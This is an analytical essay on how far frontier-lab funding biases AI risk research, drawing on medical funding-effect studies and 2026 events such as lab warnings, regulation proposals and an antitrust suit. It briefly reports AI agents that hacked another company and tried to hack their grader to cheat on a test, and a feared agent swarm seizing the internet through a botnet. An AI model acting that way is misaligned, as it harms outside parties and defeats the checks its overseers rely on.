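# Judging AI risk research funded by frontier labs when it is unclear which conclusion the labs prefer

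## The funding effect and what it needs to predict a bias

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They also pay for research on how dangerous those models are, some of it done by their own employees and some by outside researchers. Legislators, customers and journalists who rely on this research face the question, much older than AI, of how far a funder's interests shape a study's findings.

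In medicine and nutrition, researchers have spent about four decades comparing company-funded studies with studies that had other backers, and the company-funded ones favour the company more often. Many readers therefore lower their estimate of a drug a little when the favourable trial was funded by its manufacturer. This rule works because readers know which result the manufacturer wants. A frontier lab's preference is much less clear, because the lab might benefit from a result that makes its models look dangerous or from one that makes them look safe. Without knowing which result the lab prefers, a reader cannot tell in which direction to correct for bias.

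### Measuring the effect

A sponsor is whoever pays for a study, including a company that pays its own staff to do it. The funding effect is the tendency of sponsored studies to reach conclusions that favour the sponsor more often than other studies do. The term came out of drug research. Sheldon Krimsky, a science-policy scholar at Tufts University, recounts in *Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Bias Research?* (2012) that in the mid-1980s social scientists compared company-funded drug studies with related ones funded by nonprofits or government agencies, and found that the outcomes correlated with the source of the money. Medical journals were just then starting to ask authors about their financial interests, and the studies could not have been sorted by funder without those disclosures. Krimsky's *Combating the Funding Effect in Science* (2010) reports that the share of science and medical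 journals requiring disclosure rose from 16 percent to about 85 percent in surveys taken between 1997 and 2009.

The main measurement comes from Cochrane, a network that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. Lundh, Lexchin, Mintzes and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, gathered 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors, and pooled the comparisons where they could. Sismondo (2021), in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, says those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

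The pooled figures are risk ratios, the share of industry-sponsored studies with a given outcome divided by the share of other studies with it, so 1 means no difference. For favourable efficacy results the ratio was 1.27, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.17 to 1.37, from 25 papers. For favourable overall conclusions it was 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51), from 29 papers. If 50 of every 100 independent studies have favourable efficacy results, a ratio of 1.27 means that about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies do. The gap is substantial, but even if all of it is bias, about 50 of those 64 studies would have had favourable results under any sponsor. Lundh and colleagues graded the evidence as moderate in quality for results and low for conclusions.

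For harms, the ratio was 1.37, but the interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93 and only four papers contributed, so the data are consistent with a large effect, no effect or a reversed one. This is a reason for caution in applying the funding effect to AI, because research on AI risk is mostly research on harms, where the medical evidence for it is weakest.

Visibly sloppy work does not explain the gap in efficacy results. Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other studies on four standard checks for risk of bias: whether chance alone determined each patient's treatment, whether the people enrolling patients could foresee the assignment, how many patients dropped out, and whether outcomes went missing from the report. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment (1.25, interval 1.05 to 1.50). They did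 worse on a less standard measure, the agreement between a study's results and its conclusions (0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98). A reader who used the usual checklist would therefore have rated the sponsored trials as equal or slightly better and missed the bias.

A risk ratio compares two groups of studies with each other, not with the truth, so a gap between them does not prove bias. Sismondo argues that the gap must come from industry, because other kinds of funding have no reason to skew results in any consistent direction. But the gap could also arise without bias, because companies may fund trials of drugs that already look promising, and they can afford larger trials, which detect real differences more often.

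In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, Oostrom (2024) compared psychiatric trials that tested exactly the same drugs under different sponsors. A drug still appeared substantially more effective when its own manufacturer paid. In trials comparing the antidepressants Effexor and Prozac, according to ScienceBlog, Effexor came out ahead in 12 of the 14 that its maker, Wyeth, funded alone, and in one of the three with other funding. Observable features of the trials, such as dosage and length, did not explain the difference. Publication bias, the tendency for unwelcome results to go unpublished, explained an important part of it, and Oostrom suggests that preregistration may help.

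The effect is also uneven. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* reports that, in surgery, five of 11 studies found a link between industry sponsorship and positive outcomes and six did not. Krimsky stressed in an interview for *Study finds conflicts of interest pollute science* that the effect is a statistical regularity. It holds across populations of studies but does not settle whether any particular study is biased.

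### How a sponsor can act on a study

A sponsor has several ways to move a result without falsifying anything.

- It can choose the question: a survey of food-industry research cited in *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* found that 40 percent of the projects concerned lack of exercise and 10 percent concerned highly processed food.
- It can shape the design, for instance through the comparison drug, the dose, the length of the trial or the kind of patient enrolled.
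- It can steer the analysis, as happened in trials of the drug gabapentin where, according to the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), a statistically significant outcome took the place of the one specified beforehand.
- It can control the reporting, and seven of the 19 gabapentin trials in that case never appeared in print.
- It can choose the researchers: Sismondo estimates that 70 to 75 percent of drug companies' spending on trials goes to contract research organisations, firms that run trials for hire, and not to independent scientists.

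Sponsors usually have access to these channels. Lisa Bero, who co-wrote the Cochrane review, described a set of 200 industry-funded drug trials led by academics at the National Academies workshop. The sponsor took part in the design of 92 percent of them, the data analysis of 73 percent and the reporting of 87 percent. Of 80 lead authors who answered questions, a third said the academics had the final say over the published text.

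None of this biases results in a fixed direction. An unsuitable dose can make a drug look worse than it is, which may be what the sponsor wants if the drug is a competitor's. Someone who knows only that a sponsor controlled the dosing can tell that the result may be off, but not whether it is too high or too low.

### Three premises

To predict a bias from the source of funding, then, a reader needs three premises:

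1. The sponsor has a stake in the answer.
2. The stake points in a direction that the reader knows.
3. The sponsor has a channel through which to affect the study.

If the sponsor has no stake in the result, nothing explains a bias, and if it has no channel of influence, it cannot bring about the result it may hope for. If the reader does not know which result the stake favors, they can predict only that the research may be wrong in some way, which is true of most research. The preferred finding is the result that would benefit the sponsor most on a given question, before a given audience, at a given time. The direction of bias is whether the sponsor's influence pushes an estimate up or down. A reader needs to know the preferred finding to infer the direction of bias.

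In most drug research, this premise is too obvious to state. It is easier to notice in fields where sponsors with opposite interests study the same question.

One such field is the treatment of schizophrenia, where companies test their antipsychotic drugs against rivals' drugs. Heres and colleagues (2006), in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, collected 42 reports of these head-to-head trials, 33 of them sponsored by drug companies. Their main test used 30 of the 33. They excluded two because they had no abstract, and one because the company had contributed money but had no say over the data or the report. They replaced the drug names in the abstracts with "Drug A" and "Drug B", removed the doses, and asked two physicians who did not know the sponsors which drug came out better. The physicians agreed in every case, and they picked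 the sponsor's drug in 27 of the 30 abstracts (90 percent), including 19 of the 21 that were peer-reviewed.

The paper's title describes a circular result. If olanzapine is better than risperidone and risperidone is better than quetiapine, quetiapine cannot also be better than olanzapine, at least on a single scale of merit. The innocent explanations for the Cochrane gap don't help much here, because companies on both sides had similar money and skill, and the winner tended to change with the sponsor.

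The dosing of risperidone suggests how a trial could come to favor its sponsor's drug. Research from the mid-1990s had found that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 milligrams a day, and that higher doses added side effects but no benefit. Its manufacturer ran trials at 2 to 6 milligrams, while competitors consistently used higher doses, with some protocols allowing 12. Several trials capped olanzapine at 15 milligrams, below its most effective dose of 20. The link between sponsor and winner is solid, but this explanation of how it arose is a reasonable guess. Heres and colleagues call this part of their analysis speculative, describe most of the flaws as subtle, and found no sign that sponsors set out to mislead. They also point out that the nine trials without company funding were small, with between nine and 113 patients per group.

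*Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* (Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero, 2016) examined 31 published reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect body weight. The sweetener industry had paid for four. Its competitors had paid for another four, including three funded by the sugar industry. The remaining 23 had government or nonprofit funding or named no funder.

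| Who paid for the review | Reviews | Results favourable to sweeteners | Conclusions favourable to sweeteners | High risk of bias on standard checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweetener industry | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Competing industries | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Other or undisclosed | 23 | 1 | 15 | 20 |

All eight industry-funded reviews reached the conclusion that suited their funder. If sponsorship had no effect, four favourable and four unfavourable conclusions would match the funders' interests this completely about once in 70 times. As in the Cochrane review, the standard checks did not distinguish between the two groups.

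Four reviews on each side is still very few, and the comparison with the other 23 is less reliable than the one between the two industries. For favourable results the risk ratio was 17.25, with an interval from 2.34 to 127.29, so the size of the effect is almost entirely uncertain. For favourable conclusions it was 1.52 (1.14 to 2.06), and it lost statistical significance when Mandrioli and colleagues dropped the reviews that named no funder. The sweetener industry called the comparison unfair because two of its four reviews contained a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, and most of the others did not, as ConfectioneryNews reported in *Bitter feud* (2016). Mandrioli answered that the team had followed the accepted standards for systematic reviews. A better answer, though it rests on a single case, is that one of the competitors' reviews also contained a meta-analysis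 and came out against the sweeteners.

Mandrioli and colleagues also sorted the reviews by whether any author had financial ties to the food industry, a comparison that bears more directly on the direction of bias. Of the 22 reviews with such an author, 18 reached conclusions favourable to sweeteners, compared with one of the nine without (the original text gave four of nine, a misprint that Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero fixed in a *Correction* (2020)). The other four were the only reviews that competitors of the sweetener makers had funded. A reader who knew only that an author had ties to the food industry would have guessed wrong in those four cases, but would have guessed right if they also knew that a competitor had paid for the review.

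Before counting anything, Mandrioli and colleagues had to decide which conclusions were favourable. They counted "the evidence is inconclusive" as favourable because it does not refute the view that the drinks do not cause weight gain. That choice is sensible, but it requires knowing beforehand what a sweetener company wants. The Cochrane review relies on the same kind of knowledge, because it counts a result as favourable if it favours the sponsor's product. The direction premise therefore helps readers apply the funding effect to a new study, and researchers cannot measure the effect without it.

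### Why drug approval makes the preferred finding easy to see

In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration decides that it is safe and effective enough for its intended use. The Petrie-Flom Center's *The Funding Effect* notes that this process gives manufacturers a strong motive to promote a drug's effectiveness and play down its risks. An outsider can infer this motive from the rules alone, without knowing the executives' beliefs or long-term strategy, because hardly any strategy for selling a drug benefits from evidence that it harms patients.

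Regulatory approval is the clearest case of a sponsor having a preferred finding, because the sponsor's main interest depends on a single decision by a single audience, and a result means the same thing for every company that applies. Ordinary competition for customers can also determine which finding a sponsor prefers. It was enough to show what each sponsor of the sweetened drink reviews wanted, though no regulator's decision depended on them.

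No body in the United States approves frontier AI models before release as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. State AI laws place duties on developers, but the decision to release stays with the lab. No single regulator's decision therefore determines the commercial value of a study of a model's dangers. Legislators, customers, investors and rival companies may all read the same study and respond differently. Some responses may reward a high-risk finding, one that makes an AI system or AI in general look more dangerous than people had believed, while others may reward a low-risk finding, one that makes it look less dangerous.

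AI risk research funded by frontier labs meets two of the three premises. The labs have a stake in what people believe about AI risk, and they have more channels for influencing the research than most drug companies do, since they own the models under study and employ many of the people who study them. The third premise is missing because it is unclear which conclusion the labs prefer. Someone trying to repeat the Cochrane comparison for AI risk research would get stuck before reading any studies, because they would not know which results to code as "favourable to the sponsor".

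### Statements, in-house studies and paid outside studies

Public argument about whether labs exaggerate or understate danger tends to mix three kinds of evidence. The first is a statement by an executive, who might tell a newspaper that AI could cause a catastrophe or tell a conference that the fears are overblown. The second is a lab's own study, in which employees test a model and the company publishes the results. The third is an outside study that a lab funds, where the researchers work elsewhere but depend on the lab for money and perhaps for access to the model.

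The medical evidence applies reasonably well to both in-house and outside studies, because Lundh and colleagues counted a study as industry-sponsored if the company performed it or paid for any part of it. Since their ratios combine the two kinds, they cannot show how much protection an outside researcher provides. Sismondo suspects that it is often little. He argues that companies and their contractors design, analyse and write up most sponsored drug trials, even when academics appear as authors, and he finds it more natural to say that such a company is acting in its own interest than that it has a conflict of interest. That description fits a lab's study of its own model very well. How well it fits an outside study depends largely on how much influence the contract allows the lab.

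Lundh, Heres and Mandrioli, with their colleagues, all counted studies, not interviews or speeches. Applying the funding effect to a chief executive's remarks therefore extends the evidence, and the figure of 1.27 cannot be carried over. The extension has some support, because the Cochrane gap appeared in written conclusions as well as in results, and a conclusion, like a speech, is partly a matter of judgment and wording. At the National Academies workshop, Bero described an analysis of reviews on secondhand smoke that tested topic, year, peer review and sponsor. Only the sponsor was associated with what the reviews concluded. Interests that can bias the conclusion of a scientific review probably have some effect on an interview too.

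But a statement by a company's leader lacks most of what made it possible to measure the funding effect in sponsored trials. It has no protocol to compare with the published version and no method that an outsider could repeat, and there is no obvious set of disinterested speeches to serve as a control group. The premise that a funder has a way to influence the research hardly applies, since a speaker can slant a statement without influencing anyone else's work. Listeners also know which company the speaker runs, whereas people find a sponsored trial persuasive partly because it looks like any other trial.

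The confusion is most harmful when people argue from one kind of evidence to another. A critic may point to a lab leader's dramatic warnings and conclude that the lab's technical reports must overstate risk as well. The warnings are some evidence of what the company wants a particular audience to believe, and so of which conclusion may serve its interests. They do not show whether the same wish influenced the people who designed the tests, or whether those people had the same audience in mind.

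## How findings of high risk can benefit a frontier lab

A drug company seldom gains from evidence that its own drug is dangerous. Critics of the frontier labs think AI is different, and they have described four ways a high-risk finding could benefit a lab. It could convince customers and investors that the technology is powerful. It could lead to rules that hurt rivals more than they hurt the lab. It could keep attention on future catastrophes while the present harms of AI go unregulated. Or it could give the lab a reputation for being careful in a reckless industry.

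None of these benefits requires anyone to lie, since a sincere warning can be as profitable as a cynical one. Still, much of the public quarrel is about sincerity. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Alexander (2026) points out that experts outside the companies are just as worried and that the labs' leaders gave the same warnings before they had labs. This is good evidence that the leaders are sincere, but it doesn't show whether their warnings are profitable.

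### The warnings of September 2026

All four arguments came up at once in the autumn of 2026. That July, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, to try to cheat on a cybersecurity test. The breach rattled even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a leading advocate of fast development. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that he said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training and that the industry might have to pace itself. In early September, an Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, publicly resigned and called for a pause.

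A few days later, on September 12, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The essay gave two reasons for slowing the improvement of models: AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of agents might do. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed that every frontier lab give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators employee-level access.

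Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, noted that Anthropic buys a great deal of data-centre capacity from Musk, which may make this agreement among rivals less impressive than it looks.

The essay is a statement rather than a study, but it rests partly on studies. Amodei linked to Anthropic's research on models that seek rewards, its report on malicious users and its August risk report. Essays like this are a common way for lab-funded findings to reach the people who might reward the lab for them.

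Two weeks later, Garance Burke of the Associated Press wrote in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) that the companies stood to gain, since they had political goals before the November midterm elections and money to make from their coming share listings. Analysts and former government evaluators told her that the companies seemed to want public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own safety rules. She also reported that the companies had treated Coxon's resignation as an opportunity to present themselves as cautious leaders when they needed new capital. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, pointed to the recent pause in training.

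The case for a commercial motive here rests mostly on timing. The warnings came shortly before the listings and the elections, but also two months after the Hugging Face attack and within days of a resignation that had set off a public outcry. A lab that cared only about safety might have spoken in the same week. Anthropic's reply somewhat weakens the charge that it invented a concern to suit the listing, but not the charge that the concern is profitable, since a company can earn money in 2026 from a position it took years earlier.

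### Danger as proof of capability

In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng summarized the hype argument by saying that a technology powerful enough to destroy the world has to be worth a lot. According to this argument, when a lab finds that its model can do something dangerous, such as break into computer systems, buyers conclude that the model could also do their own difficult work. They would then buy more of it, or investors would pay more for the company, and these gains would exceed whatever the lab loses by frightening people.

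The buyers' reasoning is sound for some findings. Finding a flaw in software takes the same skill whether the aim is to exploit it or fix it, so a test of a dangerous capability is also a test of a valuable one. The reasoning applies much less well to findings of misalignment, which show a system pursuing goals its makers did not intend. The agents in the Hugging Face incident attacked targets nobody had assigned them and tried to hack the program that was grading them. A company considering running agents on its own network would see that behavior as a defect. If evidence of danger does work as advertising, it should tempt a lab to exaggerate what its models can do, but not how often they disobey.

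The last step, from impressing an audience to making a profit, has the least evidence. Ng says that a few entrepreneurs have used the supposed dangers to stir up investors' interest, but he names none. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) reports that some critics saw earlier warnings as a way to "gin up excitement". Neither source gives figures for sales or valuations before and after a warning. The coming listings show that the labs had a strong reason to please investors in September 2026, but not that talk of catastrophe pleases investors.

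An older reply to the hype argument, from 2024, is that anyone who thinks fear is the best way to sell AI has to explain why the people who sold most of it did not use fear. By then the claim that AI companies were talking up extinction for profit had spread from critics on the left to Republican politicians such as Ted Cruz and JD Vance. Yet most heads of the largest technology companies were playing down the danger. Satya Nadella of Microsoft had said he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI. Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called the fear of an AI overlord overhyped, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had been dismissive for years. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large models, had compared the technology to a microwave oven. Nvidia's market value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in about two years while he talked like this.

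The reply is reasonable but incomplete. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta had large businesses to fall back on, while OpenAI and Anthropic were young companies that had to persuade investors to finance something that did not yet exist. A story about world-changing power might have been worth more to them. Altman's stated view of the danger has shifted over time, and he may have been responding to the evidence or to OpenAI's needs. In 2015, the year he co-founded the company, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In late 2023, when OpenAI was famous and well funded, he said that he did not expect extinction. By September 2026 he was warning again.

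Some of the labs' harshest critics reject the idea that the warnings are only advertising. Two days before Amodei's essay, the political communication scholar Karpf (2026) wrote in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* that the insiders who sound the alarm believe what they say. He questions their judgement, though, and argues that the public should not believe them.

### Rules that burden rivals

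Alexander calls regulatory capture the most popular suspicion about the labs. In this account, a lab publishes a high-risk finding and legislators respond with rules. The rules protect established firms like the lab, because complying costs them less than it costs their competitors, who have to raise their prices, offer less or leave the market.

A company might ask for a rule that raises its own costs because the rule can raise its rivals' costs by more. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Steven Salop and David Scheffman, 1983) explains how this can be profitable. Suppose a rule adds $1 to an established firm's cost of serving each customer and $3 to the cost of its smaller rivals. The rivals raise their prices, which lets the established firm charge $2 more without losing business, so it makes $1 more profit on each customer. In general, a firm profits from a costly rule if, at its present level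 of sales, the rule raises the price it can charge by more than it raises its average cost. The tactic has an advantage over selling at a loss to ruin a competitor, because the firm need not lose money first and the competitor need not go bankrupt.

Safety rules can easily burden small companies more than large ones, since much of the cost of testing a model and reporting on it does not depend on how many customers the model has. A compliance bill of $10 million a year would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion and 20% for one that takes in $50 million.

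A rule also needs political support, and firms that would profit from it are poor advocates for it. The economist Bruce Yandle described the usual solution in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists supported bans on Sunday liquor sales because they thought drinking on Sunday was wrong, and bootleggers liked the bans because they closed the legal competition for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a reason they could repeat in public, while the bootleggers quietly made money. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen applied the story to AI, casting people who sincerely fear the technology as the Baptists and the heads of AI companies as the bootleggers. Amodei, who runs an AI company and says he fears the technology, would belong to both groups.

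The rule in Yandle's story may still be a good one, since closing the shops may well have reduced drinking. The bootleggers cared about the form of the law, which stopped legal sales and left theirs alone. So the details of the rules a lab proposes, and who would find them expensive, can help show whether the lab is seeking a moat.

The critics have some evidence here. In a second article, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argued that Amodei wants the government to impose on the whole industry the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, and that all of his proposals benefit Anthropic. In its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic asks that frontier developers test their models, publish the results and explain how they evaluate catastrophic risks, all of which California and New York already require. The policy would add regular risk reports and at least one independent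 evaluator. A lab that already has these in place would pay little extra, but a frontier competitor without them would have some work to do.

The same details count against the idea that the rules would crush start-ups. The rules apply to frontier developers, and Lawfare notes that Amodei repeatedly urges legislators to spare smaller companies that do not work at the frontier. If the rules create a moat, it would have to keep out companies that are at the frontier or about to reach it.

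Developers of open-weight models are the most likely to suffer. They publish the weights, the trained numbers that make up a model, so that anyone can download and run it. A lab that keeps its weights private can watch how customers use a model, block some of them and withdraw the model if it proves dangerous. An open-weight developer cannot do this after release, so it could not comply with a rule that required such control. Ng says that companies training large models have already pushed governments to place heavy burdens on competitors, including open-weight developers. On the day the essay came out, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making a case to "stop open source" and concentrate power in Anthropic.

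That goes further than the plan, since the three steps Amodei lists don't include a ban on open weights. But Berkowitz also quotes Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, who called the same day for a national law that would require testing and let the government block the most advanced models if they proved unsafe. Whether such a law would end open-weight releases at the frontier would depend on what counted as unsafe, and high-risk findings would shape that definition.

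The people who make the moat argument often have interests of their own. Palihapitiya is an investor, and Ng says he strongly favours open source. Johnston (2026) contends in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups with reasons to want AI unregulated have been spreading the claim that safety worries are a corporate plot. These interests do not refute the moat argument, just as Amodei's shares in Anthropic do not refute his. Ng says that motives are hard to guess and that he prefers to debate a policy by its effects.

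### Purdue and the original OxyContin

Drug regulation provides a clear precedent for a company gaining from a finding that its own product is unsafe, even though it is usually easy to see which finding a drug company prefers. OxyContin is an opioid painkiller in a slow-release tablet. People who crushed the original tablets could snort or inject the whole dose at once. In April 2010 the Food and Drug Administration approved a version that was harder to crush and dissolve, and that August the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, stopped shipping the old one.

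Other companies wanted to sell generic copies of the old tablets. American law allows them to copy a withdrawn drug unless the agency determines that it was withdrawn for reasons of safety or effectiveness. Purdue therefore had more to gain from a finding that its old tablets were dangerous than from a finding that they were fine, and it argued to the agency that they were unsafe. The agency agreed in April 2013, just as the patent on the old tablets was expiring, and said it would not accept or approve generics based on them. It wrote in the Federal Register that the two versions had the same therapeutic benefits, but that the original was easier to abuse by snorting or injection, so its benefits no longer outweighed its risks.

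Purdue had sold those tablets for about 14 years, and in 2007 an affiliated company had pleaded guilty to a criminal charge over claims that OxyContin was less addictive and less open to abuse than other painkillers. The old tablets were no more dangerous in 2013 than when Purdue was selling them, but Purdue now had a replacement to sell, so the finding it preferred had reversed. The regulator did its own review and accepted the finding Purdue now preferred, which is a reason not to treat a profitable conclusion as false.

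A frontier lab could be in a similar position. Suppose it sells a new model with strong safeguards, while open-weight developers offer models about as capable as the lab's previous one, with safeguards that users can remove. The lab might then benefit from evidence that those capabilities are dangerous without safeguards, even though it sold them itself last year. The comparison fails at the final step, because no American agency can bar those competitors from the market based on such a finding. Heck's proposal would give the government something close to that power.

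### An agreement to slow down

Amodei's call for coordinated limits on progress raises a different economic question from the cost of complying with rules. Each lab may prefer that they all slow down rather than all race, but each does better by racing whatever the others do, so they all race. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A lab that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, but Amodei wrote that a coordinated strategy would give labs time for safety work without "sacrificing commercial advantage".

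An agreement among labs to slow down has the same structure as a price-fixing cartel. Each cartel member would like all of them to restrict supply but is tempted to cheat, and an agreement holds them to the restriction at their customers' expense. The two cases differ in whether the restraint protects people outside the industry from a real danger. High-risk findings are the main evidence that it does, so any lab that wanted an agreement for commercial reasons would want those findings too. Karpf observed that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. An agreement that preserved the labs' relative positions would have preserved Anthropic's lead.

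Six days after the essay, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed a lawsuit based on the cartel interpretation in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the four named plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They allege that the coordination began to take shape in July, when senior employees of several labs signed a statement about the pressure not to slow down alone, and that the companies largely reached their agreement on September 12, through the essay and the replies to it. They argue that slower progress gives subscribers less for their money. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for rules or an antitrust exemption.

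The complaint's allegations are unproven, and its central evidence is public statements. Antitrust law requires an agreement, and competitors who say the same thing in public have not necessarily agreed to do it. Amodei had also raised the legal problem himself in his essay, which suggested that the government mediate the labs' discussions or issue a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Firms forming a secret cartel would not usually suggest this publicly. Altman had replied to the essay that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work. The plaintiffs may find that remark useful, although he was not responding to the lawsuit. The four companies had not commented when Huamani's report appeared.

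Alexander argues that all the supposed corporate plots would be "incredibly dumb" as strategy. Events gave this view some support. Within a week of the essay, the labs had been sued, and President Trump had rejected their calls for regulation and asked why they wanted rules that could bankrupt them. Senator Josh Hawley had said in a recent hearing that there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption. Anthropic was also asking for a law that would let the government block Anthropic's models, shortly before it hoped to sell shares.

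Yet the plan had some success. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that by November a White House accord had advocated steps similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators across the industry, though he was still only outlining what federal legislation might contain. Alexander's objection is also stronger against a scheme designed in advance than against opportunism, in which a lab facing a public outcry it did not plan chooses, among the honest responses open to it, the one that suits its business. Burke's account of how the companies used Coxon's resignation describes such opportunism.

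There is good evidence for the first steps of the moat argument and little for the last. The labs published warnings and asked for rules, and some of those rules would cost Anthropic less than its competitors. The claim that the rules would raise the labs' profits is a prediction from economic theory. Nobody could have observed this effect as of September 2026, because the federal rules did not exist yet.

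### Attention drawn from present harms

Journalists and legislators can follow only so many issues at once. If a lab's findings about future catastrophe take up their time, they may do less about harms that AI already causes, and the lab avoids rules that would have cost it money. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, made this argument to the Associated Press, saying that talk of existential risk had again pushed aside present dangers, including military systems that already kill people.

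Amodei's essay partly fits Burke's complaint. Its opening list of risks includes loss of control, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption, but omits military use and the environmental impact of data centres. But Burke also says the companies were turning attention away from "uncontrolled hacking incidents", and a hacking incident was one of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down.

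*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) gives the fullest historical version of the argument, comparing AI with tobacco. In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research, and other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies found a new strategy, which is to talk about much larger future harms instead of casting doubt on present ones. He points out that official documents on AI risk from 2016 in the United States and 2021 in Europe did not mention the collapse of society. In the spring of 2023, while European legislators were negotiating the AI Act, Musk and others called for a moratorium on new models, but none of the executives among them observed it. That spring the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed a letter about extinction.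 By September the president of the European Commission was repeating that letter's words and praising voluntary rules, and a few months later she was pushing to weaken the Act.

Kayser-Bril infers the motive from this sequence of events. He doubts that there was a secret meeting and thinks executives more likely noticed how well the story worked. But ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and a sudden jump in what the public could see AI do would have increased talk of catastrophe whether or not any company gained from it. Worry about extreme risks also tightened the AI Act in some ways, as well as softening it. The final law placed extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, on the grounds that these models could pose systemic risks.

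A wish to distract from present harms also doesn't easily explain which companies warn of extinction. The companies with most to fear from rules about those harms should be the most eager to change the subject. Kayser-Bril himself mentions that Meta and YouTube had recently been in court, accused of designing addictive products. Their experts asked for more evidence, as the tobacco companies had done. Yet Meta's chief executive is among those who have dismissed talk of extinction.

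Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi directly tested one step of the argument, that warnings of catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three survey experiments with 10,800 people. Some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, and others saw headlines about its immediate effects or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. The experiments measured how members of the public felt after reading a few headlines. Distraction could still happen in a legislative committee, which has a limited number of hearings, but the people who make the argument have not measured it.

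### A reputation as the careful company

A lab that publishes alarming results about its own models may look more honest than one that publishes nothing. Engineers who worry about AI would then prefer to work there, cautious businesses would prefer to buy from it, and officials would be more willing to trust it. Ng mocks the resulting sales pitch that a competitor's AI is dangerous and the seller's own is safe.

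Amodei provides the best evidence for this incentive, and none of the other three arguments has evidence as direct. In his November essay, he says that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates since its founding, and that many joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down about the practice, and reports that once a few have done so, those companies nearly always take more interest in it. He says something similar sometimes happens with customers and the media. He uses this to show that good conduct spreads, in what he calls a race to the top, and describes the forces behind it as very strong. His account is also first-hand testimony that a reputation for care attracts skilled staff. However, he gives no figures for how many candidates would have joined anyway, and he has an obvious interest in believing that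 responsibility benefits a company.

Investors may respond in the same way. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the large labs could hold back smaller competitors by presenting themselves as the safest bet for investors, chipmakers and providers of computing power. *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) quotes him describing "a wall or a moat" that needs no legislation, because suppliers and investors would build it by choosing whom to back. This was a forecast, and he named no deal that a lab had won this way. In OpenAI's reply to Burke, Bourgeois did accept part of the premise, saying that people want to know AI is being developed safely and that this starts with what companies like OpenAI do themselves.

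Amodei answers the suspicion by saying that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. If so, Anthropic has at least partly earned its reputation for caution, and a lab that profits from being careful has a reason to be careful. But outsiders can see a published warning much more easily than they can check the care behind it, so a lab might be able to get some of that reputation with warnings alone.

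Employees can check, and some have not been reassured. Coxon left the company with the strongest reputation for caution because, in his words, it was "gambling with our lives". In the same week, Joe Benton, who had worked on safety at Anthropic, said he had left to hold AI companies accountable. Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere but remarks that Amodei is not worried enough to delay the share listing. An alarming result improves a lab's reputation only while people believe the lab has the danger under control. A result showing that the lab could not control its own best model would destroy the reputation it had built by publishing alarming results.

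## How findings of low risk can benefit a frontier lab

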